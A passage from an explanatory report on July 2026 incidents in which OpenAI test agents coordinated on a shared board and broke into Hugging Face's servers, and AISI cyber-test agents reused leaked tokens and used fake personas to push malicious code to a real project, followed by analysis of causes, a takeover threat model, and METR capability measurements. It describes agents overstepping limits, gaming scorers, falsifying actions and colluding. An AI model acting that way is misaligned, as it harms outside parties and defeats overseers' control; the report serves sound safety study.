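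Some volunteers needed persuading. One had promised to shut down its own test program as an experiment, which would almost certainly have made it fail, but then tried to put this off for two hours. Another agent urged it to "honor" its commitment because the results could "save hundreds". The volunteer seems to have gone ahead, though the investigators could not confirm this. In a different experiment, a coordinator gave permission only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath".

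By their own reckoning, the agents gave up less in these sacrifices than the language suggests. Many volunteers were nearly out of budget or believed they were already poisoned. One agent with a large budget left agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agents often gave weight to the group's interests, but only to a limited extent. Agent 49903, which had proposed the reporting programs, deleted its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

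### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the effort to understand the scorer. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might contain useful records of earlier test runs, and it asked whether anyone on the board had login credentials. The next day an agent called 38148c found some left exposed on the internet and posted them. Wijk and colleagues say it found two that worked, while OpenAI puts the number at 14.

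Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent reproduced it and reported it on the board. The investigators found that, among the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, the share taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. This rise is strong evidence that the agents influenced each other, because isolated agents would have had no reason to change course together just after one of them made a discovery.

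However, most of the agents had a reason to join besides following orders. A model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its classification, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, but only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping others. The agents therefore had much the same goal before the attack began, and they learned from the board of an opportunity to pursue it. After joining, agents specialised in different parts of the attack, and a few coordinators, including JAN183411 and LILY, directed others to particular "lanes".

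A message from another agent could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, reasoning that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to approve the action.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, but Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. The attack slowed, but OpenAI's timeline lists further intrusions that afternoon and evening, so the remaining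 agents could evidently continue without those coordinators. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July.

### What the agents knew about the rules

The rule against using other routes to the flag was explicit, and many agents recognised that the attack broke it. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". It is less clear whether they knew they were not supposed to talk to each other. One agent called the board "a covert mailbox", and another thought it was risky because the task had not told agents to help one another. But an OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, so the agents may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions.

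A few agents refused to take part, including one that concluded another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. Others took part but set limits, such as not deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. None tried to alert a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that had considered it. Some of these thought reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

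The case supports a stronger claim than the Tampere experiment, in which nobody had forbidden the agents to cooperate. OpenAI had intended its agents to be isolated, and they communicated to pursue a plan that many of them recognised as outside their instructions. Their coordination was also collusion, because it worked against the interests of Hugging Face and of the people trying to measure the models' abilities.

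### Where the coordination failed

The agents' largest mistake was believing that the scorer checked more than the flag. OpenAI's version checked only whether the flag was correct, so any agent with the universal method could have passed by submitting its flag. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist, and they found no general way to do so during the period the investigators studied. OpenAI notes that all this work brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

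Communication between agents helped spread the mistake. In its handover, PHASEONE10841 told its successor that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained the flag, and PHASEONE[big] built its projects around that belief. Agents warned newcomers not to look at their own flags. A single agent could have tested the belief by submitting its flag and finding some way to report the result, but the investigators describe no successful test.

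Agents also ignored the rules they had made. One noted that many others were violating a hold but decided to keep to it. Another announced a risky step and allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. A third found that someone had overwritten its files despite a hold, and wondered whether this was careless or malicious. During the attack, agents complained that one participant was blocking everyone else's work and had "ignored our pause requests".

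The agents tried to find out why their sandboxes sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, but the quality of their research was uneven. One volunteer deliberately tried to cause a crash and never came back, and within ten minutes others had warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. Agents also dropped an early theory that memory shortages caused the crashes after others reported crashes that did not fit. But some then inferred patterns from very little data. One agent wrongly predicted when the next wave of crashes would arrive and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

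These failures count against the idea of a single machine mind, and OpenAI says that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". They don't count against coordination, because two agents can adjust their actions to each other on the basis of a shared mistake. Wijk and colleagues found it hard to tell how much of the coordination brought the agents closer to their goal and how much distracted them from it.

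### How the investigators traced the messages

Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The copy contained about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. By matching the two, the investigators could often see why an agent wrote a message, which agent read it and what the reader did next.

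To check that they weren't missing many agents, they chose 100 messages at random and had a model search the transcripts for the author of each. It found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and identified a likely author for six more. This largely rules out the possibility that people wrote the messages, as some did on Moltbook.

The same check had exposed a serious gap in the transcripts earlier in the investigation. On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack to an author in that set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which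 the investigators already had.

The fuller set changed both their numbers and their understanding. On their third visit, they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the name of an agent, usually PHASEONE[big], the coordinator.

On 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to "an autonomous AI agent system". The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of them took place on 11 July, also the message board's busiest day. This supports the investigators' timeline, although a count of actions can't show how many agents were responsible or whether they were cooperating.

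OpenAI discovered its role by accident. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to stolen credentials, some of them for Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel those and learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack it was investigating. By then, 11 days had passed since the first message on the main board.

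### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI chose the period and questions the investigation covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. It allowed the investigators to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, so many of the thoughts in the report are paraphrased. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that concern about discouraging future cooperation affected some of their judgements. A commenter on a forum copy of the report called the terms "extremely restrictive" and argued that the law should require companies to submit to independent investigations after serious incidents.

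The final transcripts came mainly from a search for agents that had used the board. They are a good source on what those agents did, but they can't show how likely an agent was to join. The finding that 9 of 30 agents received work from PHASEONE[big] also applies only to agents that used the board, not to all the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. The rest is missing because crashes erased parts of some transcripts and others end too early. The agents also communicated in other places, including file-sharing services, though apparently much less. Agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. The investigators found only small and obvious tests of this, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

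AI agents did most of the analysis, which is perhaps its most awkward limitation. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They spent about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits to run it. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities", and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

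This warning applies most to the classification of agents' motives and some of the stories about sacrifice, which depend heavily on the model's judgement. It applies much less to the digital signatures, because a program can check whether a signature matches a key. The investigators also read many messages and some selected parts of transcripts themselves, and OpenAI and Hugging Face described the same attack from their own records. Even if the model made the group look better organised than it was, there would still be strong evidence that agents answered one another, passed on work and changed their plans as a result.

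It is harder to say how much the agents gained by cooperating. The investigators believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is a judgement, not a measurement, except for the reports on the scorer, which by their nature required more than one agent. A proper test would be to run the same agents again with the board closed and compare the results. The investigators could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and blocked researchers from accessing it.

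## What caused the July 2026 incidents and how they are interpreted

Twelve days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, began taking unapproved actions on the public internet. Some used accounts that other agents had left behind. AISI ran its agents mostly on a different company's model and in a different set-up, so comparing the two incidents helps to separate general causes from those specific to one test.

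### The British cyber tests

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs.

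| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they are not 17 separate signs of misbehaviour. The agent searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for names from the simulated network. It found a real project with a matching word in its name and tried to get malicious code into it. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, says the run lasted more than 30 hours. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific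 instructions to do so.

This episode, the most serious of the four days, is not evidence that agents coordinated. The agent created several fake people and had one of them vouch for its code. A summary of its reasoning, reproduced by Willison (2026), includes a plan to delay a comment so that it would look like "independent feedback rather than coordinated". AISI attributes all the fake identities to this one agent, although Willison describes the false reviewer as a second agent and Anderson writes that Anthropic's agents "coordinated" while putting pressure on the maintainer.

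### What the agents left for one another

The evidence of coordination comes from a different part of AISI's account. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used these. According to Chaos Labs, a Mythos 5 agent had publicly posted an access token, a string that works like a password. Agents in separate runs used it to take over the same account and began using a shared code repository as a message board. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also found the token and used the account.

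This is very strong evidence of influence. Two agents will not independently produce the same long random token, though two copies of a model may think of the same project name. AISI also had records of all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages by Chaos Labs' count, so it could see which agent did what. The influence passed from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one, so it did not depend on the agents being copies of the same model.

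The evidence that agents adjusted to each other is weaker. Neither report quotes an exchange in which one agent answered another or two agents divided up a job. An agent can use an abandoned account without the previous user knowing or acting differently. Agents may have had real conversations on the message board, but probably only a few did, since AISI found unsanctioned actions in just ten runs. Chaos Labs says in its heading that the agents formed a "swarm", which is a strong word for what this evidence shows. AISI plans an independent review with METR, which could show how much the agents said to each other.

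It is also unclear whether the agents knew that contact was against the rules. AISI was assessing them independently, and the prompt put people and systems outside the range off limits. But according to Chaos Labs, the prompt did not specify how agents could use the public internet.

### Tasks that agents could not solve

Many agents in both incidents believed that they had no permitted way to finish. In OpenAI's test, tasks that none of its models had ever solved made up 22% of the total but 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. This is strong evidence of a link between unsolved tasks and use of the board, but timing may explain part of it, because agents that are stuck keep working after others have finished and so have longer to find the board.

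The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 78% of the tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited as intended. That estimate may be too high, or the models may have found some of the answers by unintended routes, which OpenAI's scorer did not check for.

The earliest message that OpenAI describes, the request on 12 May for a missing file, also resulted from an impossible task. At AISI, some prompts mistakenly marked the intended way into the network as off limits, so agents wrongly concluded that they could succeed only by breaking the rules. But AISI points out that agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed.

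Most stuck agents did not join in. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly among them, about 4,400 or more had a task that no model had solved. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from that group, they would make up at most 27% of the group. An impossible task seems to make this behaviour much more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

### Shared systems and similar agents

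In both incidents, the people running the tests had provided a channel for another purpose. At OpenAI, the channel was a server for installing software, and at AISI it was the internet.

After the server failure in early July, OpenAI removed the agents' shared login from new runs, blocked some of the paths they had used and replaced the server. About a day after the tests restarted, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names, which shows that the coordination depended little on any one route. The shared server made the coordination possible, but it can't explain why agents looked for another way to use it.

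Wijk and colleagues suggested that agents could follow very terse messages because copies of a model understand each other unusually well. This is still a conjecture. A simple test would be to show the same messages to unrelated models and count how many they interpret correctly, but nobody has published one.

But agents can use each other's work even when they aren't copies of the same model. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Using a key, like using the GitHub token at AISI, requires less mutual understanding than following a cryptic request for help. These cases therefore don't refute the conjecture, but they show that running agents on different models is not enough to stop them from using each other's work.

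### What training may have taught the agents

OpenAI trains its leading models to hand parts of a job to subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. It believes its agents generalised from this training and began to improvise communication channels when they lacked the tool. To investigate, it reviewed chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

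This shows that the behaviour became more serious during training, but not that subagent training caused it. To show that it did, OpenAI would need to compare the model with one trained in the same way but without the messaging tool, and it has not published such a comparison.

Another, more direct explanation is that the research model learned to leave notes during training. It was in training during May and June, when agents could already leave notes on the shared server. If a note helped an agent complete a task, reinforcement learning would have made notes more likely in future, whether or not the model had ever worked with subagents. OpenAI confirms that training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Before OpenAI published its report, Willison (2026) wrote that he suspected training was key to what went wrong.

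Anderson would be less worried if subagent training were the cause, because the alternative is that agents learned to recruit others as a general strategy for getting results. He suggests checking whether Anthropic trains its models similarly, since Mythos 5 also took part in unsanctioned coordination.

The evidence that training rewarded rule-breaking is more direct. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent gained full control of its virtual computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over the training run.

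OpenAI also trained the research model to be persistent, and found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to use the message board. But that pattern could arise even if agents did not become more willing to break rules as they worked. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of finding the board each hour would find it about 10% of the time in 10 hours and 38% of the time in 48 hours. Persistence clearly gave agents more opportunities, but it is less clear whether training for persistence also made them more willing to take them.

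### What the missing safeguards explain

OpenAI ran its test without the system prompts, classifiers and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. Its chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover the test either. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. However, the company had improved that monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this is an easier test than a new incident would be.

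After the incident, OpenAI also compared how often a model attacked systems outside its task when it had a basic research prompt and when it had the prompt and software from OpenAI's products. The product set-up could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that the set-up affects whether agents attack other systems, though OpenAI calls the result preliminary and did not report the effect on messages between agents.

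A hundredfold reduction for each agent would not necessarily mean a hundredfold reduction for a group. OpenAI's main message board grew from a single request for help. If agents can recruit one another, the chance that at least one of them will start matters as much as the average rate. The result also does not show that the model has lost the tendency, which could return under a different prompt.

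### When people ask for coordination

In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes trying to reproduce the OpenAI incident at home with five agents running on GPT-5.6. Each agent had a limited number of tokens and could draw more from a common pool. The prompt instructed the agents to live as long as possible and watch for tasks, but no tasks ever came.

In the first experiment, each agent began with 5,000 tokens, and the pool held 2,000. The first agent to find that it could draw on the pool quickly did so, and the agents later began sending notes about working together. In the second experiment, the agents had to sign their messages in a single shared file. They soon found that the tool for drawing tokens also let them take tokens from each other, and one took 1,750 from another. Some used the shared file to discuss teaming up against others.

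The home experiment is limited evidence of spontaneous communication because its prompt told the agents to read a shared directory and leave "observations, questions, or useful updates" there. OpenAI had given its agents no such instruction and had meant to isolate them. Its agents also had tasks, and their difficulty with those tasks is one of the main suspected causes of the incident. The home experiment had no comparison group with private directories, so the results don't justify the claim in the title. The thefts are more interesting because snats had made them possible by accident and had not mentioned the possibility to the agents.

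People also directed the agents in GTG-1002, a spying campaign that used Claude and that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anderson groups it with the July incidents because many agents took part, but the hackers' instructions are enough to explain why the agents worked together.

### How close the agents came to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. Writing in a personal capacity, she said that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. The earlier cheating typically involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file, whereas in July more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that outlasted individual agents. Cotra thinks another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition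 and deceptiveness could motivate agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company.

She describes how such an operation might lead to a takeover. The hidden agents would weaken the company's security and monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of future models. By then, governments and militaries might depend on those models too. In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be able to establish a hidden operation within six months. This forecast covers only the first step, though some readers took it to mean a takeover in that time.

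Cotra's "50%" is an impression of how far agents have come, not a probability, and the remaining steps could be much harder than those they have already taken. One of those steps would be trying to deceive people instead of an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The agents developed this technique to fool the scorer and rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had focused on deceiving human investigators. The agents had some of the skills needed to do that, but the incident provides little evidence that they were trying to.

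OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that current models make loss of control possible. Its technical report instead describes an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. Yet agents had been leaving each other notes since May. In another case, TechSpot reports that OpenAI agents spent about six weeks using DseWiki, the small German wiki whose logs Murtuza analysed, to share answers and ways to avoid detection. Outside researchers who discovered this in late August reconstructed about 18,000 posts. Attacks on the scale of the one on Hugging Face may still be rare, but agents have improvised ways to communicate several times.

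The company's response suggests it takes several of the proposed causes seriously. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents without authority to give them.

### Misalignment that depends on the situation

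Anderson argues that the OpenAI incident points to the danger that an agent may behave well in most situations but badly in a particular one, and that its copies may behave badly in that situation too. This differs from many classic accounts of AI risk, in which a system secretly pursues the same bad goal wherever it is. Some developers argue that their models are safe because they show no sign of a consistent hidden goal, but according to Anderson, that argument would not cover failures limited to particular situations.

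The danger comes from the correlation. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of turning harmful on a given day. If they are independent, about ten will do so on a typical day, and monitors may be able to handle them. If one event affects all the agents in the same way, the average is still ten a day, but none will turn harmful on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 will on the remaining day.

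Anderson writes that this could happen because something in the agents' shared surroundings affects them all separately, or because agents spread a harmful idea to each other. The OpenAI incident has examples of both. Agents facing similar obstacles came up with message boards independently, while participation in the attack rose steeply after one agent's discovery. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged an existing tendency.

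His prediction that groups of rogue agents will become more ambitious has less support. He reasons that agents with large goals need more help, that their goals will spread, and that the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the most persistent. But he acknowledges that the agents in July kept to the modest goal of passing a test. The message board's return after OpenAI replaced the server isn't a clear example of survival either, because the agent that started the new main board reinvented the idea. Any influence from the earlier boards would have come through the model's training.

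Bariach and Law focus on agents' surroundings. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with all the fish. If nobody penalises those ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that agents need something like the laws, norms and reputations that restrain people.

The OpenAI incident supports part of this argument. A few agents refused to join the attack, but that did not stop it, and they had no obvious way to report it. However, the agents mostly wanted the same thing, whereas the boats were competing. The agents also quickly developed their own norms, including vetoes and digital signatures. These norms helped the group work together but only occasionally protected anyone outside it.

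### Whether the tests were to blame

Chaos Labs argues that people should not treat every new disclosure as evidence of AI swarms coordinating cyberattacks. It says AISI gave its agents internet access, removed their filters, had no system for blocking individual actions, and relied mainly on a prompt to keep them within bounds. On this view, the incident was mostly a failure of test design, and future tests should use technical controls to enforce their limits. Willison similarly found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents tested under these conditions attacked real targets.

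AISI largely accepts the criticism of its set-up, saying that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree and that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved. It also can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. According to Chaos Labs, the Mythos 5 agent took coincidental matches between names as a sign that two real developers were part of the exercise. If the agent believed this, its deception is weaker evidence that it was willing to harm real people.

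But internet access alone doesn't explain what the agents did with it. Agents stayed within the scope of the test in 112 of the 122 runs, including all 44 runs with the five other models, though those models may have been less capable. Weak containment also didn't force agents to offer each other help or reuse each other's accounts.

The criticism applies less to OpenAI's test. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, and the agents used previously unknown software flaws to get around the restrictions. The company's main failures were letting all the agents write to the same server and not acting on earlier signs that they were using it to communicate. Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have had whatever tendencies led them to look for help.

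The sceptics' case is strongest for ordinary use. Both organisations had removed protections that public products normally have, and most of the agents in the OpenAI incident ran on a model the company never intended to release. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

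## What capability measurements say about a singularity

When Elon Musk linked Moltbook to the singularity, he did not explain how agents talking to each other would lead to AI improving itself. In a fuller version of the argument, many copies of a model share what they discover, and the group achieves more than its members could separately. Such groups speed up AI research, which produces a better model, and copies of that model repeat the cycle from a higher level of capability.

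| Step | What it predicts | Measurement that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share discoveries | Agents change course after reading what others found | Message logs, and experiments that close the channel |
| The group outperforms its members | A team beats the best of the same number of separate agents | Team tests at equal cost |
| Groups speed up AI research | Models improve faster than they used to, because of AI | The pace of progress inside AI companies |
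| Better AI repeats the cycle | Each improvement takes less time than the last | Doubling times that keep shrinking |

The first two steps have some support. OpenAI's agents shared discoveries on their message board in July 2026, and teams of agents beat separate agents on most of the tasks that a program could score. But AI could speed up research without either step, since a single agent that writes code for a researcher also saves time.

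The last step depends on which of two effects is larger. A better model speeds up research, but the next improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, and each new doubling takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before. Each doubling will then take 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 times as long as the one before, so progress will speed up. If each doubling instead takes 1.6 times as much work, it will take about 1.07 times as long, and progress will slow down even though AI is speeding up research more and more.

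### The doubling-time test

Researchers often track AI progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it follows the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. A constant d means exponential growth, which is fast but easy to extrapolate. A singularity requires d to keep shrinking.

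In the following invented example, the horizon starts at 8 hours and the first doubling takes 120 days.

| Horizon | Day reached if d stays at 120 | Day reached if each doubling takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 120 | 120 |
| 32 hours | 240 | 216 |
| 64 hours | 360 | 293 |
| 256 hours | 600 | 403 |
| 8,192 hours | 1,200 | 536 |

The doubling times in the last column add up to 120 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 600 days, even with infinitely many doublings. The formula therefore gives an infinite horizon on day 600. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something would break the pattern before then, but growth to infinity in a finite time is the mathematical idea behind the word "singularity".

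The two patterns are hard to tell apart early on, because after two doublings they differ by only 24 days. A single drop in the doubling time isn't enough to distinguish them either. If it falls from 200 days to 130 and stays there, growth is exponential both before and after the change.

### METR's time horizons

METR, whose staff helped investigate the OpenAI incident, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents attempt more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six independent runs per task. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success on a task from the time skilled people needed to complete it. The measure is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%.

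An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR (2026) put the doubling time for models since 2019 at about 196 days. For models since 2023, it was 165 days (error range 129 to 211) with the original tasks and about 131 days with an enlarged set. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit after a correction in March 2026 gave 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158).

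Progress has therefore become faster, but these figures don't show that it is still accelerating. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But METR's later estimate for the whole period since 2023 is 129 days, about the same as the figure for 2025 alone, so the growth of the horizons could have sped up once and then continued exponentially at the new rate. METR also found that a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted its data much worse than an exponential, though it ran that test only on models released up to March 2025.

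The horizons of the newest models are much less certain than the doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. This range spans more than three and a half doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace, so the jump between the two models is weak evidence on whether growth was accelerating.

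The range is so wide because the models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR often had to estimate how long people would need for those. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

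METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are also imprecise, but this matters less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in those figures could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly they double. An error that grows with task length would, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one that would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

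Doubling the time a task takes people may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons would double faster as models passed through this range, even if the models were improving at a steady rate. This could explain some of the apparent speed-up at short horizons, but not fast growth well beyond 30 minutes.

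The tasks are tidier than most work because they have clear instructions and a program can score them. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes.

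METR's definition of a task also excludes the work at which groups have the clearest advantage. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could divide them up. A large group of agents could therefore get through far more work without any change in the time horizon.

### Other measures of progress

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

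The best score had doubled about four times in 13 months. It can double only once more before it nears 100%, so its growth will have to slow even if the models keep improving as fast as before. A percentage score can therefore show that AI has become much better at something, but not the unlimited growth that a singularity implies.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar puzzle environments, have risen even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026, while people could solve every environment. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. With software adapted for OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%,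 so the software around a model can account for a large part of its score.

An index made from many tests avoids some of these problems, because new tests can replace those that models have mastered. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into a single scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order depends on the subject, as Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but scores 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

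Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, found that progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but it had only about a year of earlier data to compare against.

High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

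These measures share a deeper problem, which Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* by comparison with temperature. A rise of one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether a one-point rise on a capability scale always means the same improvement, so the same progress can appear to accelerate on one scale and stay steady on another. If a horizon doubles every 129 days, for example, its graph in hours curves sharply upward, while the graph of its logarithm is a straight line. The doubling-time test therefore measures task length, and whether AI is becoming "more intelligent" at an increasing rate depends on which improvements count as equal.

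The choice of measure has begun to matter for policy. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he objected to using perplexity because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could make its models far more capable while staying under the limit.

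### AI's effect on AI research

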